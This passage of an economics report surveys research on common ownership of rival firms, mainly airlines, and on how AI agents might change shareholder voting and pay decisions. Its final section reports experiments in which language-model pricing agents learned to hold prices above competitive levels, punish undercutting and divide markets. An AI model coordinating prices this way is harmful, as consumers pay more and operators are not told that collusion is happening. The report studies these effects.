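Azar and Ribeiro (2021), in *Estimating Oligopoly with Shareholder Voting Models*, used data from 2015 to 2017, when no major airline was in bankruptcy. In their model, managers own a few shares in their own airline and would maximise its profit if left alone, but they are worse off when shareholders vote against them. Azar and Ribeiro used the data to estimate how strongly these votes influence managers. They found that airlines gave some weight to their owners' other holdings, but substantially less than the standard formula for κ implies, and they could reject both zero weight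 and the formula's full weight. The table shows what the model implies for the last quarter of 2017, compared with what it implies without the holdings in question. The Big Three are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

| Overlapping holdings | Average fare | Passengers | Industry profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investors, within airlines | +10.7% | −15.6% | +16.3% | −7.5% |
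| All investors, across industries | −6.3% | +8.5% | +7.4% | +6.1% |
| All investors, both | +4.0% | −8.2% | +24.4% | −1.8% |
| Big Three, within airlines | +2.7% | −4.6% | +5.1% | −2.2% |
| Big Three, across industries | −4.6% | +6.0% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| Big Three, both | −1.9% | +0.8% | +10.7% | +2.0% |

If these estimates are right, the index-fund companies at the centre of the political argument slightly lower air fares, while other investors with stakes in several airlines raise them.

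The estimates depend heavily on whether the model includes investors' holdings outside the airline industry. Azar and Ribeiro allow these holdings to lower the cost that they infer for each airline. They also ran a simpler version in which, as in earlier studies, every airline responds to its owners to the same degree. When they left the outside holdings out of that version, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that airlines maximise only their own profit. This may explain part of the disagreement among earlier studies. It also means that the case for an effect on fares depends partly on an effect of outside holdings on airlines' costs, which few economists had thought of measuring.

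### Owners of the whole economy

The reasoning behind the second effect is as follows. When an airline adds flights, air travel becomes cheaper relative to other goods, so other goods become more expensive relative to air travel. Companies that sell those other goods gain. A shareholder who owns them as well as the airline therefore has a reason to want more flights. In the model of Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, a firm's markup is proportional to

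s + (1 − s)κ_within − κ_across

where s is the firm's market share, κ_within is the average weight it puts on its rivals' profits, and κ_across is the average weight it puts on the profits of firms in other industries.

For an airline with a quarter of its market, the expression equals 0.25 without common ownership. If κ_within is 0.6, it rises to 0.70. If κ_across is also 0.4, it falls to 0.30, and most of the harm is gone. If both weights are 0.6, it is 0.10, which is lower than with no common ownership. In this model, an investor who owned an equal share of every company would want each of them to charge less.

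Azar and Vives found the same pattern in airline fares. Fares rose when airlines shared more owners with each other, and fell when airlines shared more owners with companies in other industries. The net effect was to raise fares on some routes and lower them on others. The effects had the same signs when the ownership changes came from mergers of financial institutions. Common ownership by the Big Three was associated with lower fares overall. Azar was also the first author of the original airline study, so this result doesn't come from the critics.

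Critics already doubt that an airline's managers consider how their fares affect a direct rival. For this theory to hold, managers would also have to respond to a benefit spread thinly over thousands of companies in unrelated industries.

A simpler version of the argument is based on companies that buy from each other. Gerardi and colleagues give the example of Vanguard, which in early 2022 held $30.1 billion of Exxon and $27.3 billion of Chevron, but also $2.7 billion of Delta and stakes in thousands of other companies that pay for fuel. Higher margins at the oil companies would reduce profits elsewhere in the portfolio, and whether Vanguard gained overall would depend on the relative size of the gains and losses. Owning both a supplier and its customer could even lower prices, because it gives the supplier a reason to charge less. Ederer and Tecu point out that this can't fully make up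 for weaker competition between rivals, since the last company in the chain still adds a markup when it sells to consumers.

### Banks, breakfast cereal and medicines

Using a method similar to the airline study's, Azar, Raina and Schmalz (2021) found that depositors at US banks earned less interest where competing banks had more owners in common. Grundl and Gramlich (2024) found no significant correlation between common ownership and deposit rates. The 2021 result has the same weakness as the original airline regressions, so an effect on deposit rates remains unproven. Other researchers have linked common ownership to higher prices for seeds and hospital care.

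Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested models of firm conduct against breakfast cereal prices. The prices fitted better with each firm maximising its own profit than with each giving its rivals' profits the full weight implied by the shareholdings. But the test could not rule out a smaller, positive weight. The result is therefore compatible with Azar and Ribeiro's best estimate for airlines, which lay between these extremes, although the cereal data are also consistent with a weight of zero.

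Common ownership may do more to discourage new competitors than to raise the prices of existing ones. When a brand-name drug loses its legal protection, other companies may sell generic copies, which usually cost much less. Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estañol (2025) studied markets that a single brand had previously dominated. According to Ederer and Tecu, higher common ownership led to significantly fewer generic entrants in these markets. Patent settlements may be one way this happens. Xie and Gerakos (2020) found that when a generic company challenged a brand's patent, the two were more likely to settle if institutional investors held shares in both.

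Airlines may behave similarly. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) tested several models and found that the best fit was one in which airlines follow their owners' interests when deciding which routes to enter, but set fares to maximise only their own profit. This is plausible because opening a route is a large and fairly rare decision that senior managers discuss, while fares change constantly and pricing staff have no reason to think about shareholders. If the model is right, studies of fares that take the set of airlines on each route as given would miss most of the harm.

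### Research that benefits other firms

Companies tend to spend less on research than would be best for everyone, because other firms often learn from their inventions and gain part of the benefit. A shareholder who also owns shares in those other firms gets some of that benefit back, and so has a reason to support more research. But if an invention mostly takes customers from a rival, a shareholder in both firms would prefer less research.

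Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2025) found that common ownership was associated with less innovation among firms that sell similar products and more innovation among firms that use similar technology. Many pairs of firms are similar in both ways, so the overall effect varies widely. In European manufacturing, Gibbon and Schain (2023) found that common ownership increased both markups and patenting, with patents weighted by how often later patents cite them. Customers of those firms may be getting better products at higher prices. Chiao, Qiu and Wang (2021), however, found fewer patents and lower research spending on average. They also found that commonly owned firms were less likely to have patent disputes and settled them faster.

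The possible benefit is clearest for start-ups. Ederer and Tecu describe evidence that venture capital funds pass information between the companies they own and make research in drug start-ups more efficient. The same funds also hold back projects and withhold money at start-ups that have fallen behind. That may avoid duplicated work, but it also removes a competitor.

### Comparing many industries

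Studies of single industries can't show how widespread an effect is. Koch, Panayides and Thomas compared industries across the economy and found no robust relation between common ownership and profitability, prices or other signs of weaker competition. Lewellen and Lowry (2021) also found little evidence of harm.

Ederer and Tecu object that such comparisons relate an industry's structure directly to its results, an approach economists have largely abandoned because structure and results both depend on the same underlying conditions. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the original airline regressions. Schmalz (2021), in *Recent Studies on Common Ownership, Firm Behavior, and Market Outcomes*, argues that two prominent null studies define industries far more broadly than real markets. A category such as "air transport" treats two airlines as rivals even if they never fly the same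 route, in which case their shared owners have no competition to soften. Including many such pairs makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

Lewellen and Lowry's criticism of earlier work has held up better than any single null result. Many studies use mergers between asset managers as natural experiments, comparing companies that gain a common owner with companies in other industries. Lewellen and Lowry showed that the affected companies were faster-growing on average and recovered better after the financial crisis than the comparison companies. They list 64 mergers between 1980 and 2015, but the largest happened around the time of the crisis, so adding more mergers doesn't solve the problem. They recommend comparing companies within the same industry, or matching them on size and valuation. The airline study compares routes within one industry, so only the point about timing affects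 it directly.

Boller and Scott Morton (2020) studied a different event, a company joining the S&P 500. Index funds then buy the company's shares, which gives it more owners in common with rivals already in the index. The rivals' shares rose by more than general market movements would explain, and the rise was larger where common ownership had increased more. Extra demand from index funds can't easily account for this, because the rivals were already in the index. Investors seem to have expected higher profits. But share prices don't show where those profits would come from, because better management or shared research would have the same effect on prices as softer competition. Gerardi and colleagues add that the comparison companies again came from other industries.

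Gerardi and colleagues' own survey found that most published and unpublished studies report statistically significant effects of common ownership, though many of these studies use designs that Lewellen and Lowry criticised. Gerardi and colleagues knew of only two published papers that used the recommended designs, and both found improvements. One reported lower profits from insider trading, and the other reported more competition, product development and investment. Two papers are little evidence compared with a whole literature, and the first doesn't concern competition. The reviewers have also taken part in the debate. Gerardi and Schenone wrote the critique of the airline study, Lowry co-wrote one of the null results, and Schmalz and Tecu are defending their own work.

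### The cost to the whole economy

Ederer and Pellegrino estimate that common ownership reduced total surplus by 3.5 to 13.2 percent in 2021, depending on who is assumed to control companies. The estimated loss grew quickly from 1995, when it was only 1.4 percent assuming control in proportion to shareholdings. By 2021, consumer surplus was $2.4 trillion lower than it would have been without common ownership, while company profits were $1.1 trillion higher, so consumers bore the entire loss.

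The model assumes that owners' interests affect what companies do, so it would show harm even if every real manager ignored the shareholders. Its numbers are therefore not evidence that common ownership harms anyone, but they do show that the question matters. The airline and cereal studies suggest that companies give rivals' profits less than the full weight, so the model's lowest estimate is probably a better guide than its highest. The model leaves out any benefit from shared research and any harm from coordination.

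### Cartels, lawsuits and shared directors

The price studies mostly concern the unilateral effect. Explicit collusion is harder to study because researchers usually see only the cartels that authorities have caught. Abraham, Ederer and Marvão (2026), in *Common Ownership and Collusion*, avoided this problem by studying legal cartels in Sweden, which appear in a register whether or not anyone complained about them. They collected ownership records by hand and calculated κ for pairs of firms. Higher values of κ were associated with a greater chance of being in a cartel and with longer-lasting cartels, and they predicted which firms would join a cartel later.

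Most of the relation came from pairs in which the firm that put weight on its rival's profit was colluding and the rival was not. This doesn't fit the obvious explanation, that a shared owner brings two rivals into the same cartel. One possible reason is that a cartel also benefits firms outside it. In the earlier example with three firms, C earned more when A and B cut their output. Cartel members lose business to outsiders like C, but this loss matters less to a member whose owners also hold part of C.

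Abraham and colleagues also found that the weights fell immediately after a cartel ended. Collusion may therefore have influenced ownership as well as being influenced by it. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to countries where cartels are illegal, since a registered cartel doesn't have to hide.

By contrast, a study of antitrust cases that US authorities and consumers brought against listed companies found no robust link between common ownership and being sued, and some sign that companies with more common ownership were sued less. Masulis, who conducted the study with three colleagues, describes it in *Does Common Ownership Raise Antitrust Concerns?* and suggests that common owners supervise managers less closely, and that slack managers don't make the effort that collusion requires. The findings are reasonable evidence against the idea that common owners routinely organise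 cartels. They reveal little about the unilateral effect, because plaintiffs have no grounds to sue a company that competes less hard without agreeing anything with anyone.

The relation is much stronger when rivals share executives or board members. *Collusion through Common Leadership* (Herrera-Caicedo, Jeffers and Prager, 2025) uses unsealed court evidence to identify companies that colluded in the labour market. After two companies began to share an executive or a board member, the probability that they colluded rose by 11 percentage points, a ninefold increase over the usual rate. How closely the companies competed for customers or workers did not explain the result. Schmalz describes a related case in Italy, where interest rates on loans fell by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points after a reform banned banks from sharing directors.

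Because neither of these studies is about shareholders, they are relevant to common ownership only if common owners cause companies to share directors. The evidence on that conflicts. Ederer and Tecu cite two studies in which companies with more owners in common were more likely to share directors, while Masulis and his colleagues found that such companies were less likely to.

### Which findings are firm

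Economists on both sides can reproduce the correlation between the MHHI delta and airline fares. Common ownership probably affects fares, but this is not settled, and estimates of the effect's size depend on the method. The estimate of half a percent from the BlackRock deal is the closest to a direct measurement. The 10 to 12 percent figure is an extrapolation, and Azar and Ribeiro's net 4 percent depends on how their model treats holdings in other industries.

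The evidence is fairly strong that companies don't give their rivals' profits the full weight that the standard formula assigns. Researchers have rejected the full weight for cereal and airlines, and some of them believe that common ownership does harm. Calculations that use the full weight, such as the average of almost 0.7 for S&P 500 companies, should therefore be read as upper limits for most industries.

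The findings on market entry deserve more attention than they have received, because they come from two industries and concern decisions that large shareholders could plausibly hear about and influence. However, there are only a handful of these studies. One good new dataset could change the results for banks and for the economy as a whole, as well as whether the Big Three appear to raise or lower fares.

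The evidence for the collusion found by Herrera-Caicedo and colleagues is stronger than the evidence for most of the price effects, because it comes from court records and doesn't require a model of what firms would otherwise have charged. The collusion also involves a person who can carry information from one company to another, whereas most of the price studies relate shareholdings to prices without observing what happens in between.

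## How a shareholder's interests reach a firm, and what AI changes

A fund can't set an airline's fares, but it can vote at shareholder meetings, talk privately with the airline's executives, approve their pay, or leave them alone. It can also help elect a director who already sits on a rival's board, and it often takes voting advice from a firm that advises many of the airline's other shareholders. The evidence on these channels comes from human investors, so claims about what AI agents would change are inferences.

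### Votes

Executives have reason to care how shareholders vote, because a vote can unseat a director or block a merger. Merger votes give the clearest sign that investors look beyond the company whose shares they are voting. A 2008 study by Matvos and Ostrovsky, cited in Forsbacka's *The Proxy Advice Industry and Common Owners' Coordination* (2024), found that institutions considered their stakes in both the buyer and the target. Charoenwong and colleagues (2022) studied actively managed funds, whose managers choose which shares to hold. They found that funds with more common ownership were more likely to vote for directors who would link two boards and against pay tied to performance.

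A contested vote at the chemical company DuPont is harder to interpret. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted against the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who reportedly wanted faster revenue growth. Ederer and Tecu presume that this growth would have hurt rivals in which the three also held shares. But large investors may side with management for many other reasons.

Voting is a poor way for a fund with 6 percent of an airline to influence the airline's prices. Such a fund seldom decides a vote, and most board elections are uncontested. Hemphill and Kahan (2018), in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, note that there is no evidence that candidates in uncontested elections stand for any particular competitive strategy.

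Voting is also a lot of work. According to FCLTGlobal's *Beyond the Blame Game*, the proxy adviser ISS issued recommendations on more than 643,000 ballot items worldwide in 2023, up from 247,000 in 2005. An AI agent could estimate how each item would affect every rival in a fund's portfolio, which no stewardship team has time to do. This would make the fund's votes better informed without giving it more votes.

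### Private talks

BlackRock reported 2,050 engagements with 1,458 companies in 2019. Investors rarely disclose what they say in these meetings, so Shekita (2021), in *Interventions by Common Owners*, searched news coverage, regulatory proceedings and investors' own reports for cases in which common owners tried to influence companies. Shekita found thirty and grouped them by whether the owners used talks or public statements, executive pay, or votes.

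In one case, investors arranged meetings with biotech executives and demanded that they defend their drug prices better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, common owners openly told drug companies to work with rivals, stop enforcing patents and put aside their concerns about competition. Patients may well have benefited from that, so influence over several rivals isn't always harmful to customers.

The clearest case is SoftBank, a Japanese investor whose Vision Fund bought 15 percent of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2017 and added two members to Uber's board. Uber was then competing in Southeast Asia with Grab, whose largest shareholder was SoftBank. SoftBank's founder wanted the ride-hailing companies it partly owned to stop wasting money fighting each other. In March 2018, Uber sold its business in the region to Grab in return for 27.5 percent of Grab.

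SoftBank had a large stake, board seats and a founder who took a personal interest. An index fund sometimes has a large stake, but it has neither of the other two. Shekita also looked specifically for cases of intervention, so the thirty cases show that it happens but not how often. Shekita suspects they are a small fraction of the total, because common owners have to disclose so little. Hemphill and Kahan, writing earlier, drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage of direct evidence. They argued that steering a company's prices would involve many people, some of them unhappy about it, and that somebody would probably have talked.

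Talks could also help rivals coordinate. Rock and Rubinfeld describe a common owner acting as a trusted go-between that carries information between competitors. An AI agent that prepares a fund's meetings with four airlines, and records every answer, would have information about the industry that none of the airlines has. A human analyst who covers all four has similar information, but forgets more of it and has less time to compare the answers. The Norwegian fund already uses AI to prepare for company meetings, although nothing suggests that it uses the results to help companies coordinate.

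### Executive pay

*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2021) gives the most developed account of how common ownership could influence firms without any instructions from shareholders. If airline A's chief executive receives a large bonus when A's profit rises, the executive works harder to cut A's costs. A's pricing staff respond to the lower costs by lowering fares, and A takes passengers from B. This suits a shareholder who owns only A, but a shareholder who owns both airlines gains from the savings at A and loses money on B, and so prefers a weaker bonus and tolerates some waste.

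Nobody in this model coordinates, and the pricing staff don't need to know who owns the airline. They charge more because A's costs are higher than they could have been. Studies that look only for a wider gap between price and cost could therefore miss the harm.

Antón and colleagues tested whether chief executives have weaker incentives at companies with more common ownership. They measured how much an executive's wealth, including shares already held, changes with the company's performance. Ederer and Tecu report that, in the version published in 2023, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership is associated with a 10.5 percent fall in this sensitivity. The fall was 6.6 percent in the 2021 draft, so the size of the association is less certain than its direction.

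Companies with many common owners might give their chief executives weaker incentives for some other reason. To check, Antón and colleagues studied companies already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index, as Boller and Scott Morton had done to study share prices. After the competitor joined, the chief executives' wealth gradually became less sensitive to performance, with no such change beforehand. This is good evidence that common ownership affects pay, but it doesn't show that the change in pay raised the prices companies charged.

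Hemphill and Kahan reviewed earlier studies of pay, including a previous version of the 2021 draft, and thought that together they supported no firm conclusion. Some of the studies used a version of the MHHI, which can rise for an entire industry even when one company's owners stay the same. The 2021 draft avoids this problem by using the profit weight κ.

Hemphill and Kahan also question whether the strategy is profitable, because a weak bonus affects everything a chief executive does. The research that popularised the phrase "quiet life" found managers who overpaid their staff, failed to close old plants or open new ones, and ran less productive factories. A common owner bears those costs too, and gains only if the executive would otherwise have spent most of that effort taking business from other companies in the portfolio. They allow one exception. A bonus for beating the rest of the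 industry rewards an executive for hurting rivals, so a common owner could prefer a bonus for the company's own results without giving up much efficiency.

Large investors rarely object to executive pay of any kind. According to Shekita, BlackRock and Vanguard each voted against chief executives' pay in the S&P 500 only 3 percent of the time. IESE Insight's *When sky-high executive pay is a case of common ownership* describes the mechanism as closer to neglect than conspiracy. Approval rates alone can't establish even that common ownership leads to neglect, since an investor with a stake in only one airline might also approve nearly everything for lack of time.

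An AI agent could read every pay plan closely and work out what the executive would gain from starting a fare war. The same analysis would catch plans that reward failure, such as the one at the oil producer Whiting Petroleum, where executives received $15 million in cash bonuses six days before the company filed for bankruptcy. The goal the fund gives the agent determines which of these findings affects the vote.

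### Doing nothing

A common owner can also soften competition by not asking for more of it. Hemphill and Kahan distinguish selective omission from general neglect. Suppose a fund holds shares in airlines A and B but not C. It urges A to cut fares on routes where A competes with C, and to move its headquarters somewhere cheaper. It says nothing about routes where A competes with B, even where lower fares would make A more profitable. A's other shareholders agree with everything the fund says, so the fund doesn't need threats or secrecy.

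Hemphill and Kahan consider this the best-supported way for an institutional investor to reduce competition. It could explain why fares differ between routes, and it carries little legal risk. But it isn't easy, because the fund has to know which of A's opportunities would hurt B.

A shareholder can neglect its firms without knowing anything about them. An index fund that ignores every airline leaves managers free to make less effort, but Hemphill and Kahan point out that its stakes in rivals don't cause this. An equally inattentive owner of a single airline would have the same effect. Tzanaki (2021) is more concerned about passive influence, arguing in *Varieties and Mechanisms of Common Ownership* that it can cause real harm in some circumstances and that merger law is badly suited to remedying it.

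AI would probably make one of these two forms of inaction less common and the other more common. If funds neglect companies because they lack time, agents that watch every company could end much of the neglect, and managers would face more pressure to cut costs and win customers. Selective omission would become easier because an agent could do the difficult route-by-route analysis it requires. It could also happen without anyone ordering it. An agent that ranks suggestions for A by their effect on the whole portfolio would put fare cuts against B near the bottom of the list, and the fund's staff might never read that far.

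### Shared directors

US law generally bars a person from sitting on the boards of two rivals, but it happens often. Ederer and Tecu cite Nili's finding that 16 percent of S&P 1500 companies shared a director with another company in the same narrow industry category in 2016, though some of those companies may not compete with each other. They also cite Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2024), who found that a company's prices and margins rose after it began sharing a director with a competitor.

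Shareholders approve directors who sit on the boards of competing firms, but the boards usually choose them, often because they know the industry. AI changes less here than in the other channels, since the director is still a person who attends both boards' meetings. An agent could easily check whether each candidate already sits on any rival's board, and a fund could use the results to vote for or against such candidates.

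### Proxy advice

The small size of each investor's stake matters less if many investors follow the same advice. Forsbacka estimates that 70 percent of institutional investors use ISS and that its clients together hold about 20 percent of a typical company, while the largest single owner holds around 5 percent. If those clients also own the company's rivals, an adviser that wants to make them richer has a reason to recommend softer competition, even if nobody asks it to and it colludes with no one.

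Forsbacka tested this on about 90,000 meetings of US companies between 2003 and 2017. The figures below compare companies at the 90th percentile of common ownership with those at the 10th.

| ISS recommendation | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supports a director who also sits on a rival's board | +3 |
| Supports a merger | +0.02 |
| Opposes a plan to pay managers in shares | +0.1 |

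All three effects are statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts. Forsbacka argues that they have large economic implications because ISS advises on so many companies. That is plausible for shared directors, but for mergers the effect is one extra favourable recommendation in 5,000, which is too small to explain much.

The advice's influence is easier to establish. Forsbacka cites two studies in which opposition from ISS reduced investors' support for a proposal by 20 to 25 percent, and finds that 40 percent of ISS clients vote almost exactly as ISS recommends. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, report that when ISS opposed a proposal, support was 51 percent lower among institutions but only 2 percent lower among individual shareholders. They stress that researchers haven't settled how much of this difference the advice causes.

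An asset manager that replaces ISS with its own AI system, as JPMorgan did with Proxy IQ, takes its shares out of that block. Its agent would presumably consider only its own clients' holdings. The incentive to compete less aggressively could be just as strong, but each agent would influence fewer votes.

### Why an asset manager might not try

Hemphill and Kahan doubt that most of these channels explain the higher air fares that some studies have found. A pay plan covers the entire airline, but the original airline study probably measured mostly variation between routes, since it compared about 7,000 routes over only 56 quarters. Antón and colleagues dispute this, because in their model commonly owned airlines compete less hard on routes where they face each other than on routes where they face an independent rival. Hemphill and Kahan also note that the airline study measured control by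 voting power, and that Vanguard disclaimed voting power over more than 90 percent of its shares, which leaves BlackRock as the main one of the largest holders that could explain the result.

Even a manager that wanted to steer fares would find it difficult. It would have to work out which fares to change, tell the airline, persuade it to give up profit, and check that it had done so. The people who could do these things work in different departments and have different goals. Industry analysts know the most about airlines, but their job is to predict share prices, and the votes are controlled by other staff who know little about fares. Fund managers care about their own funds.

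Fidelity's holdings show how far those interests can diverge. At the end of 2016, Fidelity reported holding 5.5 percent of Southwest, 7.3 percent of JetBlue and 10.7 percent of Spirit. But its Contrafund held 1.9 percent of Southwest and no shares in any other airline. The fund's manager would have had good reason to oppose a plan that sacrificed Southwest's profits to raise those of the other airlines, even if the plan benefited Fidelity's holdings as a whole.

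Another obstacle is that votes on pay or directors may take years to change how a company competes. Actively managed US share funds replaced about half of their holdings in 2011 alone, so many would no longer own the same rivals by then. Index funds keep their shares, but they have little need for industry analysts, so they employ few people who could design such a strategy. Most of Vanguard's 954 meetings with companies in 2017 dealt with governance, boards and pay.

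Asset managers may also earn little from raising the value of their clients' shares. Index funds charged an average of 0.09 percent a year in 2016, so an index manager that raised the value of its clients' shares by $1 billion would earn about $900,000 a year in extra fees. A manager's fees may even fall when its clients gain. Hemphill and Kahan calculate the effect if the asset manager Primecap persuaded United to do something that cost United $500 million and earned Alaska Air $700 million. Primecap's clients would gain about $5 million, but its own fees would fall by about $10,000, because most of the gain would go to a fund with lower fees. A better return could also attract new clients, but they respond to how a fund does relative to others, and an index fund is designed to match its index.

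The manager alone bears the risks. It could face an antitrust case, or a claim that it had sacrificed one client's interests for another's. The airline's executives could also expose the scheme if the manager pressed them too hard. Hemphill and Kahan conclude that the case for broad reform is unproven, and that common owners who can influence companies would also push them to become more efficient.

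The Sling, a website on competition policy, answers the weak-incentive argument by arguing that voting against a director who favours aggressive competition costs no more than voting for one. That is true of casting the vote, but it used to cost much more to find out which director favours aggressive competition and how such competition would affect the rest of the portfolio.

### What cheap analysis removes

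Stewardship teams have limited attention because each specialist covers hundreds of meetings. AI agents could largely remove that limit. They could also weaken the barriers between departments. If the same system serves the analysts and the voting staff, the voting staff can use industry knowledge they never had. Carrying out a strategy would then take fewer people, so fewer might object to it or reveal it. On the other hand, an agent that explains its votes might leave a detailed record for every meeting. That record could include the kind of internal memo that Hemphill and Kahan imagine investigators finding, which calculates how American's losses would become Delta's gains.

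Cheap analysis does not give the manager a motive, because the manager still earns 0.09 percent and the legal risk is no smaller. It doesn't give the manager control either, because executives can ignore a well-argued letter as easily as a bad one.

AI also doesn't supply facts that companies keep private. In most industries, unlike air travel, an outsider can't see the prices that individual customers pay, let alone next year's expansion plans. A fund could ask for such information in a private meeting, but Hemphill and Kahan warn that the fund might then have to stop trading the company's shares until the information became public.

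On balance, these points suggest that AI would do little to help a fund dictate fares. It could help much more with selective omission and votes on pay, where the fund already has a lawful role and has mainly lacked the time to work out where its interests lie.

### One vote on a pay plan

Suppose, as before, that a fund owns 6 percent of each of four airlines, and an AI agent casts its votes. Airline A's board wants to replace its chief executive's mostly fixed salary with a large bonus tied to A's profit. The agent predicts that the executive would respond by cutting costs and fares. A's value would rise by $200 million, and the combined value of its three rivals would fall by $260 million. Cheaper business travel would add $100 million to the value of other companies in which the fund owns 6 percent. These numbers are invented.

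| What the agent maximises | Change in the fund's holdings | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value of airline A | +$12.0 million | For |
| Value of the four airlines | −$3.6 million | Against |
| Value of everything the fund owns | +$2.4 million | For |

The agent makes the same forecast each time, and only its objective differs. If it is told to maximise A's value, it votes for the plan, and passengers probably get lower fares. If it is told to maximise the portfolio's value, it could vote either way, depending on whether it counts only the airlines or also the companies that buy tickets. Including those companies is the logic behind Azar and Vives's finding that owners with stakes across many industries can favour lower fares. An agent that analyses one industry at a time would leave them out and vote against the plan, even though the fund as a whole would lose.

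The portfolio vote is also easier to reverse. If the rivals would lose $190 million instead of $260 million, the four airlines together would gain, and the agent that counts only them would change its vote. That agent might prefer a different plan, such as a bonus for moving to a cheaper headquarters, which saves money without affecting fares. It can't put that plan on the ballot, but the fund could suggest it to A's board.

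The vote against is worth little to the asset manager. Avoiding a $3.6 million loss preserves about $3,240 a year in fees. If the fund's 6 percent stake has a 2 percent chance of deciding the result, the expected benefit is about $65 a year. It may be less, because US shareholder votes on executive pay are generally advisory. No manager would pay an analyst to study A's rivals for a $65 benefit, but an agent might do it for a few dollars. AI can therefore make a very weak motive enough to act on, as long as nobody accounts for the legal risk.

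The manager might never consciously choose between these objectives. If it tells an agent to act in the best interests of the fund's investors, the agent could reasonably conclude that it should protect all four airlines as a group, because those investors own all of them. Forsbacka's theory of proxy advice rests on the same reasoning. Hemphill and Kahan think the safest course for an asset manager is to base its voting recommendations on the value of each company alone. An agent would need an explicit instruction to do this. Even then, if the manager later adjusted the agent according to the whole fund's returns, the agent could learn to favour votes that protect the portfolio.

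### If every client had a representative

AI could also shift these decisions from asset managers to their clients. Large managers already let some clients choose a voting policy from a short list, but only 2 percent of eligible individual investors took part in Vanguard's pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each client a language model that learns the client's views and votes accordingly. The paper describes how such a system could work and how researchers could test it against people's real votes, but reports no experiment of its own.

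The model estimates the probability p that each client would support a proposal. The fund weights each estimate by v, the client's share of the fund's money, and adds them up:

support = Σ_i v_i p_i

Suppose support for A's pay plan is 55 percent. Fulay and colleagues would let the fund either divide its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. Dividing them would weaken a common owner's influence, because the fund's 6 percent stake would become 3.3 percent for and 2.7 percent against, which nearly cancel out. Casting them all with the majority would not, because the full 6 percent would still go to one side.

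Even then, the block breaks up only if the clients disagree. Fulay and colleagues hope that the models could eventually predict how people would vote if they had more time and knowledge. But clients of the same index fund own the same airlines in the same proportions. Representatives that considered only the value of those shares would all vote the same way, and the block would re-form without anyone organising it.

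But clients also buy plane tickets. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that keeps 0.5 percent of its money in airlines has $250 in airline shares. If softer competition raised the value of those shares by 10 percent, this person would gain $25 once, and lose most of it on the first ticket that cost $20 more. A representative with data on how often its client flew might well vote for the fare war. Whether it had that data would depend on what the system asked the client. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting general background as well as views on particular policies, and warn that the models may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others'.

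However, Hemphill and Kahan observe that dividing a large owner's block does not address harm that comes from inaction, and that it weakens the pressure on managers to run their companies well. If thousands of representatives cancel each other out, A's chief executive may keep the fixed salary and the easy job that comes with it.

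## Whether AI agents learn to coordinate

Pricing software could also raise fares, whoever owns the airlines. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether separate pricing agents learn not to undercut each other, first with simple learning programs and then with language models. Almost all of the experiments involve agents that sell something, and only some of the results apply to agents that own shares.

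### Why undercutting can stop paying

In the earlier airline example, A's agent gains $100 a day by cutting its fare from $220 to $200, until B's agent reacts. If B's agent never reacts, A's agent learns to undercut. Suppose instead that B's agent matches the cut the next day, and that A's agent values a dollar tomorrow at 95 cents today. Staying at $220 is then worth $228,000 in total and cutting is worth $201,500, so an agent that has tried both often enough keeps the fare at $220.

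This only works if the agents compete repeatedly and can see each other's fares, or at least infer them from their own sales. B's agent also has to punish the cut. It does better to return to $220 after a while, since a permanent fare war costs B as much as A.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple programs can discover such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The situation is the set of prices from the previous round. After each round the agent updates one entry:

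Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation, p the price the agent charged and π the profit it made. The last term is the highest entry for the new situation s′, discounted by δ. The learning rate α, often 0.15, controls how far one round moves the estimate. The agent charges random prices at first and gradually switches to the price with the highest entry. Two of these agents, with no way to communicate, ended up charging prices above the competitive level. As Lee (2026) describes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

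Some economists think the agents' high prices are partly a failure to learn. An agent that stops experimenting too early may never learn that a lower price would earn more, so it keeps its price high even if no rival would retaliate against a cut. Q-learning is also impractical for most businesses because training is long and costly, and competitors can easily exploit the trained agent. Language models avoid the long training because they start with some knowledge of pricing.

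### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used and ran it for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning retaliation or price wars or revealing that the competitor was also software. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and wrote itself short notes for the next round. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand, and when the two sellers use different algorithms.

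Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Neither would look suspicious to a compliance officer. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but with the first, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn.

The agents given the first text also wrote more about avoiding price wars. Because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its decision, Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They reset a simulation to an earlier round, replaced the agent's notes with notes from another run that warned against a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a low price with several rounds of low prices of their own, a response that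 weakened over time, roughly like the punishment in the airline example.

Firms can also avoid competing by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents choose how much to produce of two goods over 50 rounds. Firm A's unit cost was 40 for the first good and 50 for the second, and firm B's costs were the reverse. Under standard competition, each good would sell for about 63, and the cheaper producer would supply 64 percent of it. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped producing the good that cost it more. Consumer surplus fell to 73 percent of its competitive level, close to the 67 percent that a full monopoly in each good would leave. Neither firm returned to the market it had left, although doing so would have immediately raised its profit.

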